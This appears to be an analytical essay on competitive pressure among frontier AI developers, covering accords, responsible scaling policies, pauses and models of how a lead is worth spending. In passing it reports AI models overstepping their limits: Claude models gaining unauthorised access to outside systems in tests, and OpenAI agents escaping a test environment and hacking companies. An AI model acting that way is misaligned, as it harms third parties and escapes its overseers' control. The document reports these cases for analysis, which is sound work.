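The evidence that people play Unsafe more when they fall behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just played Safe, each additional step a participant was ahead was associated with about 25% lower odds of playing Unsafe. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. After playing Unsafe against an opponent who played Safe, participants were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again the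 further ahead they were.

Fernández Domingos and Han note that these patterns came from exploratory analysis and don't establish cause and effect. Their experiment also can't show how much competition increases risk-taking, because every participant faced one rival and the same prize. Testing that would require varying the number of rivals or the prize, or having some people play alone. Participants' risk-taking also endangered only themselves, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm the rival and everyone else. The experiment modestly supports the idea that one company's carelessness spreads to another, but it provides no number for estimating the effect of a launch.

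### Google's response to ChatGPT

The best-known case of a company reacting to a rival's launch is Google's response to ChatGPT. Google was already close to the front in research and had a chatbot, LaMDA, that it had not released widely. In December 2022, less than a month after ChatGPT's launch, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. In April it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind.

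These events show haste, but a company can hurry without taking more risks. The New York Times reported more direct evidence of pressure in January 2023: Google planned to speed up its reviews of AI products and "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing them. If the report is right, Google changed how much safety it would give up for speed. It was probably considering the risks of a 2023 chatbot, such as false or offensive answers, so the report doesn't show that Google would accept more risk from a system that could escape human control.

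ChatGPT's largest effect was probably on the prize, since it showed how many people wanted a chatbot and threatened Google's search business. At first it had less effect on the number of close rivals, because Google was already one, but the boom that followed attracted others. The launch may have narrowed the gap between OpenAI and Google by leading Google to combine its research teams. Hostility also grew, or at least became more public. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge in February 2023 that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google.

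Part of Google's response may have come from learning rather than competitive pressure. In Choi and colleagues' terms, OpenAI ran an experiment that benefited Google. Google learned that a company could offer an imperfect chatbot to millions of people without causing a disaster, which gave it a reason to release its own even if it didn't fear losing customers.

The added pressure from the launch may not have lasted. If GPT-4 would have started the same commercial contest about 15 weeks later, as Christiano's view implies, Google and OpenAI would be competing about as hard by the takeoff period with or without the launch. If the launch instead made the contest permanently 9% stronger, it would add about four percentage points of risk in Gan's model, which would be far more harm than the one to four weeks of lost time are likely to have done.

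The smaller effect seems more likely, because today's prize depends mainly on what AI can now do. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Sums like these would attract fierce competition even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The effect could be larger if companies still have habits they formed in 2023. The first-round choices in the experiment are consistent with that, but they are weak evidence about a company with thousands of employees.

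### The White House accord

Companies can also try to reduce pressure together. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, keep an internal team that makes sure those controls work, use an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and it sets no penalties.

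The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Amodei had argued earlier that month that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He signed anyway, but told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

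The accord doesn't change the number of rivals, the gaps between them or the prize, which are three of the five influences on pressure. Gan therefore concludes that it won't slow the race, though its audits could make AI safer by getting companies to do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But labs would also raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, taking computing power from customers, because safer systems give them less reason to wait. With the same share used for safety and a common rule on speed, the probability of catastrophe would be 4%.

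In this model, labs respond similarly when safety research becomes more productive. With labs at their old pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if each month of safety research taught researchers a quarter more. But labs would speed up, so the risk would fall only to 66%. The more productive research would make the race faster but still lower the risk, so a faster race alone doesn't show that safety research did harm.

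The accord could still affect how hostile the companies are to each other and what they know about each other. They agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which might build some trust, although Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Outside auditors could eventually help companies confirm that their rivals were slowing down. But the accord doesn't require anyone to publish audit results, so for now a company that wants to pause can't rely on audits to find out whether others are pausing too.

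Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago Harris, observes that a firm may want industry-wide rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Amodei's support for a slowdown is therefore consistent with both concern for the public and Anthropic's commercial interests. The accord's text allows that governments may later write its four layers of control into law. Such a law would make the audits compulsory, but each company would still choose its own speed unless lawmakers also limited the speed of all of them.

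## Checking whether a more careful developer gained the lead

Because the White House accord leaves each company free to choose its own speed, a lot depends on which company is ahead and how it uses its lead. People who funded, founded or joined frontier developers for safety reasons often say they put a more careful developer in front. That claim holds only if their action moved a developer towards the front, that developer is more careful than the one it displaced, and it stays more careful when a delay would make it lose customers or its position.

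Suppose a safety-minded newcomer enters a race between two large developers, A and B, and several smaller ones. These figures are invented:

| | Chance of leading without the newcomer | Chance of leading with the newcomer | Chance of being careful under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0% | 35% | 60% |
| Developer A | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Developer B | 40% | 28% | 50% |
| Others | 10% | 7% | 10% |

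The newcomer raises the chance that the leader is careful when it matters from 36% to 45%. This gain is much smaller than the newcomer's 35% chance of leading, because it might not stay careful and because some of the developers it displaces might have been careful too. If the newcomer's own chance of being careful under pressure is 40% instead of 60%, the gain is less than two percentage points. If that chance is below 35%, its arrival makes the leader less likely to be careful.

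### OpenAI as an alternative to Google

OpenAI's founders set out to change who leads AI development. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed that a foundation should own the technology and that safety should be "a first-class requirement". By November he was planning bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

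The emails contain little evidence that Google was careless. Musk's complaint about DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, was about power. He wrote that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He later said that he and his co-founders had created OpenAI to keep any one company or person from controlling AI. Concern about concentrated power is a reason to want a second developer, but it doesn't show that the second would take fewer risks.

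OpenAI clearly passed the first test, since ChatGPT put it ahead of Google in the public's eyes and in the market. It did less well on the second, because Google had been more cautious about releasing products and had held back its chatbot LaMDA. But Google may have been protecting its reputation and search business more than guarding against catastrophe, so its restraint in 2022 is weak evidence of how it would have handled a far more dangerous system.

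OpenAI was under competitive pressure from the start. On the day of its public launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion of funding instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI wouldn't sound hopeless next to Google or Facebook. Two months after the launch, he wanted to give OpenAI "a high sense of urgency" and warned that it would "get whipped by Deepmind" if it didn't hire the best people.

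The safeguards the founders had planned did not hold up well. OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Altman, but brought him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board had the formal power that the 2015 plan relied on, but couldn't use it without risking the company. Earlier in 2023, OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned.

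OpenAI's founders did better by their own standard, which was preventing a monopoly on AI. Several companies now have models of similar strength, so neither Google nor anyone else has AI to itself. But donors who wanted a careful developer to lead had a different goal, and OpenAI's success in preventing a monopoly is no evidence that they achieved it.

### Open Philanthropy's seat on the board

Another way to get a careful leader is to make a leading developer more careful. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, tried this with a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. It expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than the money (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about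 once a week and to argue for more research on alignment and future policy problems. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the wider arrangement in reply.

Open Philanthropy already considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two most important organisations of their kind, so its case didn't depend on moving OpenAI forward. In the example above, if developer A had a 50% chance of leading, making it ten percentage points more likely to stay careful would raise the chance of a careful leader by five points, without anyone having to found another competitor.

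The money could still have helped OpenAI advance. The grant was for general support, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing AI. Thirty million dollars was 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI had announced, but donors gave much less than that in the early years, so the grant was a larger share of what OpenAI actually received.

Open Philanthropy planned to judge the partnership after three years by whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing AI risk, and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping OpenAI become one. It doesn't seem to have published an answer. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, before ChatGPT and the dispute over Altman. The grant may have made OpenAI somewhat more careful for a time, though a board member's influence is hard to observe from outside. The commercial pressure that followed was far more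 than one director could offset.

Open Philanthropy had described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with it. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties gave the foundation unusually good information about OpenAI but made it a less independent judge. Within four years, both Amodeis had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic.

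### Anthropic's reason for working at the frontier

Anthropic's founders, who left a company that safety-minded people had helped create, also wanted to change who builds AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. He and his co-founders thought a careful company could make the whole industry less risky than it would be without that company.

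His main argument is about Anthropic's influence on other companies. He says the aim of the "Race to the Top" is for them to copy Anthropic's safety practices, not for Anthropic to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. For instance, when candidates accept a job because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

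In the example, if the newcomer's influence made each of the other developers ten percentage points more likely to stay careful, the chance of a careful leader would rise from 45% to 51%. That is two thirds as much as the newcomer gained by competing for the lead, and it doesn't require the newcomer to win. Amodei says that the Race to the Top works to some extent from behind, but less powerfully. He also concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". So anyone defending Anthropic's place at the very front has to show that leading gives it much more influence than following closely would.

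Anthropic did follow other developers at first. It trained an early version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, got the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier. Some employees have since said this was a priority at the time, not a commitment. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than the best models then available.

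By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest public models, and METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic therefore passes the first test. Which developers it displaced is less clear. Amodei and several of his co-founders had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, so OpenAI probably lost the most when they left. But Anthropic has also competed with Google, Meta and others for researchers, customers and chips, so comparing it only with OpenAI would probably overstate or understate the gain, depending on how careful the others are.

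### Anthropic's record on care

The clearest case of Anthropic accepting a loss that a rival did not came in early 2026. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI had agreed to supply its models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think the agreement still allows a wide range of military uses.

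The episode shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up business for a principle and that a rival can quickly take its place. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do to avoid a catastrophe, because refusing a particular use of a model is different from delaying a more capable model.

Anthropic also discloses much about its own failures. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger from the company's models and its mistakes. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the automated filters that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists mistakes that include training a model directly on misaligned behaviour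 during a production run, and running unrestricted, unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's real systems during security tests. Anthropic had deliberately removed the models' safeguards against hacking for the tests, and an outside contractor's misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had documented both of these model faults before the incidents.

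In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) bases this view mainly on the models' still limited abilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

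The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions. A company that lets critics publish such a verdict is behaving better than one that doesn't ask for a review. The verdict is less reassuring for anyone hoping that Anthropic will lead safely. If the models' limited abilities keep the risk low, the risk will rise as the models improve, as it would with any developer's models.

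We can't rank Anthropic against its rivals without similar evidence about them. A company that publishes its mistakes will look worse than one that hides them. Painter (2026) discussed an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, along with patterns across the industry, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*. Google, Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic, also let outsiders examine them by taking part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risk from AI agents that companies use internally.

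On this evidence, Anthropic probably discloses more than its rivals and has more often accepted a commercial cost. The evidence does not show that its most advanced systems are much safer than theirs.

### A promise to delay that depends on having a lead

The third test looks at what a developer does when caution could make it lose its position. Anthropic addresses this most clearly in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risk. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

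Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It separated the steps it would take whatever others did from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. An appendix, which appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets out two situations in which the company does promise to delay:

- Anthropic has built a "highly capable" model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
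- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then delay as needed to match or exceed their protections.

"Highly capable" roughly means that AI could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI has plausibly helped double the pace of progress. The policy doesn't define a significant lead. If the minimum were two months, a company six months ahead could spend about four months on safety before the promise lapsed.

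Anthropic argues that the old policy didn't address a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Stein-Perlman used the same reasoning in 2023 to argue that a careful lab shouldn't slow down alone. Anthropic adds that the situation hasn't arisen yet, but looks likely enough to prepare for.

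Critics saw Anthropic as giving way to pressure. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had always talked so much about safety. He also blamed the companies for the race, arguing that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

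People disagree about whether the old policies ever promised a pause regardless of what others did. In a discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3*, one participant granted that early writing about such commitments relied on governments acting and allowed for "escape clauses". But it also said that developers would delay if their protections weren't ready, and the participant thought it would be odd to read into this the exception "unless other groups are not also delaying".

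The new promise has a weakness however one reads the old one. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all promised to delay only when they had a significant lead, at most one of them could meet that condition at any time. In a close race none would, so none would have to delay, even though pressure is greatest then. The promise is strongest when there is a clear leader, which has the least to lose by pausing.

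The condition about competitors' protections could help in a close race, because each developer would have to match the others. But it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all of them, and companies don't yet give each other that evidence. The promise doesn't bind Anthropic if even one competitor has poor protections or keeps them secret.

This is close to the situation in December 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-driven research, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. (A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold by itself.) So Anthropic may well be about to build a highly capable model. But it is very unlikely to have clear evidence that OpenAI and Google won't soon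 do the same, and unlikely to have strong evidence that both have contained the risk. If it lacks both kinds of evidence, neither promise requires it to delay.

Anthropic has weakened some parts of the policy but strengthened others. It now has to publish regular risk reports and seek outside reviews of them, and since April a trust that helps oversee the company has been able to request reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic now promises less about stopping and more about telling people what it is doing than it did three years ago. Disclosure helps governments and critics put pressure on Anthropic, but it doesn't commit the company to act on what it finds.

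### The pause of November 2026

In April 2026, after readers asked about the new wording of its policy, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it to. In the policy, the company now says it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases that its promises don't cover.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also revealed a delay to training. Anthropic had close rivals at the time, and no written promise clearly required it to wait, so this is better evidence of care under pressure than anything in its policy.

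How much a pause reveals about a developer's care depends on what the developer gives up. A company that holds back a release can still use the model in its own research, so it may lose revenue without losing its lead. Delaying training gives up more, but a short delay might make little difference. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors may have been reassured that the company was managing its risks, or impressed that it had a model powerful enough to hold back. In either case, the pause didn't hurt Anthropic's share price, so the episode can't show what Anthropic would do if pausing did.

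The company was also facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its allies, though the pause could still have been sincere. Anthropic hires many people who care about safety, so the need to keep its reputation with them is one of the pressures on it, and in this case that pressure favoured caution. A company whose employees cared less about safety might not have felt the same pressure.

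OpenAI, the rival Anthropic displaced, may be changing too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, devotes a section to OpenAI's own wish to slow the pace. If OpenAI would also hold back in the takeoff period, Anthropic's lead over it would matter less, although Anthropic might deserve some credit for the change.

### How safeguards can cost a careful developer its lead

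Safety work can also help the less careful developer. Suppose researchers show that advanced models need a long series of new tests, but no law requires them. Careful developers slow down to run the tests, while careless ones skip them and gain an advantage. If better AI also speeds up further research and attracts more investment, that advantage grows, and the researchers' discovery puts a careless developer in the lead.

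A simple model shows how much this depends on the advantage of leading. Let *L* be the careful developer's lead in months, *f* the fraction by which safeguards slow it down, and *a* the extra speed that each month of lead gives to whoever is ahead. Each month, the lead changes by

*aL* − *f*.

Suppose safeguards slow the careful developer by 10% and each month of lead makes the leader 5% faster. If the two developers start level, the careful one is 1.6 months behind after a year and 4.6 months behind after two. Without the advantage from leading, it would be only 1.2 and 2.4 months behind. But if the careful developer starts more than two months ahead, it gains more speed from its lead than it loses to its safeguards, and it pulls further ahead. This feedback makes uneven adoption of safeguards dangerous in a close race, but it protects a careful developer that already has a good lead.

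The result changes again if following is easier than leading, because a follower can copy ideas that others have already tested. If each month of lead slows the leader by 5% relative to its rival, a careful developer that starts level gradually falls behind, but the gap levels off at two months. Reasoning models sped up Anthropic's progress about a year later than OpenAI's, and Anthropic has since caught up, which suggests that following has been fairly easy. Following may become harder as AI does more of the research and companies hide more of their methods.

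The argument also assumes that safeguards slow a developer down, which isn't always true. RLHF probably helped OpenAI to keep ChatGPT open to millions of people. Good security protects a lead, because a rival that steals a model's weights doesn't have to train its own. A reputation for care can attract staff, as Amodei says it has at Anthropic. It can also attract customers. Axios reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store downloads after the dispute with the Defense Department. But a developer usually does lose time when it spends months testing a finished model, and revenue when it turns down a large contract.

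Safeguards that take little time or money also tend to spread. Anthropic's policy commits it to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better protection if it can do so at a similar or lower cost, though the policy doesn't necessarily require it to delay for this. Other companies have commercial reasons to copy a protection that customers like. Uneven adoption is mainly a problem with safeguards that take a lot of time and that customers can't see, including many of the tests that would matter most for an AI system that might deceive its developers.

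Anthropic has reached the front despite its safeguards. This may show that being careful doesn't slow a developer much, as its supporters can argue, or only that Anthropic's safeguards haven't yet been demanding enough to slow it much. The METR review gives some support to the second explanation, since it found that the low risk was due more to the models' limits than to the company's protections.

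A law that required the same tests of every developer would remove most of the problem, because *f* would then slow them all alike. Without such a law, how safety research affects who leads depends partly on what the research produces. A method that makes an expensive test quick and cheap helps the developers that already run it. Evidence that models need another expensive test slows only the developers that act on it, but without that evidence lawmakers are unlikely to require the test.

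## Judging what a careful developer's lead is worth

Until a law makes every developer run the same tests, the leader decides how much care to take. Putting a careful developer in front lowers the risk only if it does something that the developer it displaced would not have done. It could use its lead to slow down near the end of development. It could do more safety work on its own systems, which matters most if one of them turns out to be decisive. It could also influence others by setting examples that rivals copy or by persuading governments to act. Only slowing down uses up the lead, so a developer that is barely ahead can still do the other two.

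### Spending a lead on delay

Gan's value of a month gives a rough estimate of how much delay reduces risk. At full speed, the cumulative hazard of takeoff is 1.386, and each extra month removes 0.083. Suppose a careful developer is three months ahead and spends all three months on safety research. If its system accounts for all the danger, the cumulative hazard falls by 0.249 to 1.137, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 68%. If two rivals build equally dangerous systems and don't wait, the careful developer's system accounts for only a third of the danger, so the hazard falls by 0.083 and the probability falls to about 73%. If the risk at full speed is 25%, where a month removes only 0.017, the same three months lower it to 21% in the first case and 24% in the second.

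Gan calculated the value of a month for a small change in speed, so applying it to three months is only approximate. The error is probably small, since four months of delay valued this way would give about 65%, and Gan's full calculation for 4.1 months gives 66%. The value of the lead depends much more on who bears the danger and whether the developer in second place would also have waited. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI then paused its model training. If a less careful leader would also stop after a bad enough scare, a careful leader's three months are worth less than these figures imply.

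A three-month lead also doesn't always buy a three-month pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. Copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it adds less and less as the follower gets closer to a leader that has stopped. If *u* is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader stops, the leader stays ahead for

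(1 + *u*)ln(1 + *u*)/*u*

times its original lead. The AI Futures Project thinks a country about six months behind would need roughly a year to catch a leader that had stopped. The ratio is then 2, which makes *u* about 3.9 and means that copying supplies about 80% of the follower's progress.

A company leading its rivals has less time to pause. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research, it closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months while the leader pauses, because it has more computing power than the leader had when the leader did the same research. By the same formula, a company with a three-month lead could pause for about two and a half months. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google probably resemble this case more than that of a distant follower, and a rival that also copies the leader would catch up even sooner.

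### When to slow down, and how

Gan also compares ways the leading country could use its position while the follower races. The table gives the probability that either country causes a catastrophe. The middle column assumes that the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger from both, and the last column assumes that the follower carries on regardless.

| What the leader does | Risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if the follower carries on |
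|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months at the start and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Raises its safety share from 5% to 25% without slowing research | 57% | 99% |
| Uses older models for its research | 87% | 97% |
| Slows whenever needed to keep its monthly hazard under a cap | 97% | 99% |

In the middle column, two of the cautious policies, the cap and the older models, are worse than racing. Both slow the leader late in takeoff, when its systems are already very capable. The follower then nearly catches up, so for months the world faces two very dangerous projects instead of one. A leader that looked only at its own systems would miss this, because when there is no follower, the cap lowers the risk those systems pose from 75% to 65%.

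This is a concern for developers that plan to slow down only when their models look dangerous, because that plan resembles the cap. Gan's case for pausing as takeoff begins is stronger when a follower is racing, because the follower is still weak at that point, so a careful leader could wait too long to pause.

How a developer uses its lead can matter as much as how long the lead is. In his paper on risk ceilings, Gan imagines a lab that spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows the full-speed path a year late. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so progress that would have taken half of the lab's computing power now takes only an eighth, and the lab can use the rest for more safety research. If all the danger comes from the lab's own systems, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is somewhat less productive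 than Gan assumes elsewhere.

But the lab's customers would get nothing for at least two years. A company that depends on sales could hardly do this, however careful its leaders were. Gan also describes a plan in which the lab studies safety for seven and a half months first and customers lose only 4.1% of the value of five years of services. This plan still keeps the monthly hazard under a cap of roughly 1%, but only if safety research is as productive as he assumes elsewhere. A lead is therefore worth more to a developer with patient investors or public money than to one that has to keep its revenue growing.

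Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. No company is known to have a lead that long, so he wants developers to slow down together. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

### Making the first powerful system safer

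A careful developer can also make its systems safer without slowing its research, by moving resources from serving customers to safety. In the table, a leader that raises its safety share to 25% this way lowers the risk from 80% to 57% and keeps as much of its lead as it would in an all-out race. This is the most attractive option for a developer that is afraid of falling behind, because it loses sales rather than time.

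But it depends entirely on the leader's system ending the danger. If the follower carries on, the risk stays at 99%, because the follower's system is just as dangerous as before. Even the 12-month pause lowers the risk only to 94% in that case. Gan assumes, rather than derives, that the first arrival ends the danger, though he mentions a defensive intervention as one way this might happen.

People who want a careful developer to arrive first therefore need to explain how that would protect the world from the developer that arrives second. Amodei gives a partial answer: well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built ones. They could, for instance, find security flaws before attackers do. It is harder to see how they would stop a rival from losing control of its own system, unless the leader or its government was prepared to shut the rival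 down. Amodei relies more on rivals copying Anthropic than on arriving first.

Gan's model suggests that risk could fall a lot if the follower copies the leader's safety work. Suppose again that the follower carries on after the leader finishes, but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A leader that pauses for 12 months then lowers the risk from 94% to 47%. Without the copying, the same pause lowered the risk by five percentage points. The leader's extra safety research does far more good when it protects the follower's systems too, so a careful leader that kept its safety methods secret to protect its position would waste most of their value.

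But rivals may not adopt the expensive methods. The model also leaves out that a safety method can help the follower build more capable AI, as RLHF did.

### What rivals do when one developer holds back

In Gan's paper on racing companies, Gan asks what happens if one of three labs slows down alone. Each lab starts level and would otherwise use half of its computing power for capability research. The rivals choose their best response to the lab that holds back:

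| Share the restrained lab uses for capability research | Share its rivals use | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if all three labs used the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

At 0.06%, the pace that a common rule would set, the lab achieves 27% of the gain from applying the rule to everyone. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, mostly because the lab removes nearly all of its own third of the danger. If the rivals hadn't responded, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, so their slowdown accounts for only four points of the drop.

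This result doesn't measure what a careful leader is worth, because the lab gives up its position. Its takeoff lasts 69 months, while its rivals finish in about 20. Under Gan's contest rule, its chance of winning the market falls from a third to about 1%. By contrast, a leader that uses up a three-month lead finishes level with its rivals and keeps its influence.

The 57% risk is lower than the 68% or 73% from spending a lead, but a careful lab would do more good by dropping out only if nobody took its place. If its staff, customers and investors moved to a new third lab that raced like the others, the risk would go back to 75%. The lab could also choose milder restraint. At 10%, it would finish about ten months after its rivals, keep roughly a one-in-five chance of winning the market and lower the risk to 68%.

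Economists disagree about whether competitors follow when one company is cautious, and the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is more encouraging than Gan's. According to UChicago Harris, they find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. These gains appear only in some environments, as do those from a cautious public project. Firms in this model can respond by shifting resources from speed to safety, whereas Gan's labs always spend the same share on safety.

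In Gan's model, a small act of restraint can make rivals slow down or speed up. When one lab slows, each of the others becomes more likely to win. A lab that already expects to win a lot has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But with one competitor fading, the contest between the remaining labs also becomes closer, and a little extra speed does more to improve a lab's odds. For *N* evenly matched labs, the desire to protect what they expect to win is stronger if

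π > (*N* − 2)/(*N* − 1),

where π is again the winner's share of the industry's final value. With two labs, a rival always slows down in response. With three, it slows down only if the winner takes more than half of the value, with four more than two thirds, and with five more than three quarters. Gan's main example has three labs and a prize share of exactly a half, so a slight slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others, though a large one does make them slow.

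Rivals are therefore most likely to copy a careful developer when there are few of them and the winner takes most of the value. Safety-minded founders who start another company make rivals less likely to copy their restraint. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, people were less likely to switch to the unsafe option when their rival had just played safe, which suggests that restraint can spread without careful calculation, at least between two players.

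Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result also requires rivals to believe the commitment. Anthropic's written promise to delay is a poor candidate, because it mostly lapses when the company has no significant lead. The company's later steps are easier to observe. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has started to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a large model.)

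If takeoff has begun and Anthropic accounts for a third of the danger, six weeks lowers the risk by about one percentage point on Gan's figures. The 14 days are also only about a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone, which gives a rough idea of how much caution a company at the front thinks it can exercise alone.

### The calls to pace AI in 2026

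A careful leader might do the most good by helping to establish a common rule, an idea that got its first serious test in 2026. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for almost two decades. Axios reports that the disclosure pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. Anthropic later suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials decided it had similar capabilities.

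A leading company can clearly get a government's attention. But the government was responding to what the models could do, and it would probably have responded in much the same way if a careless developer had built them first. The government's restrictions on releases also did not stop either company from using its models for research.

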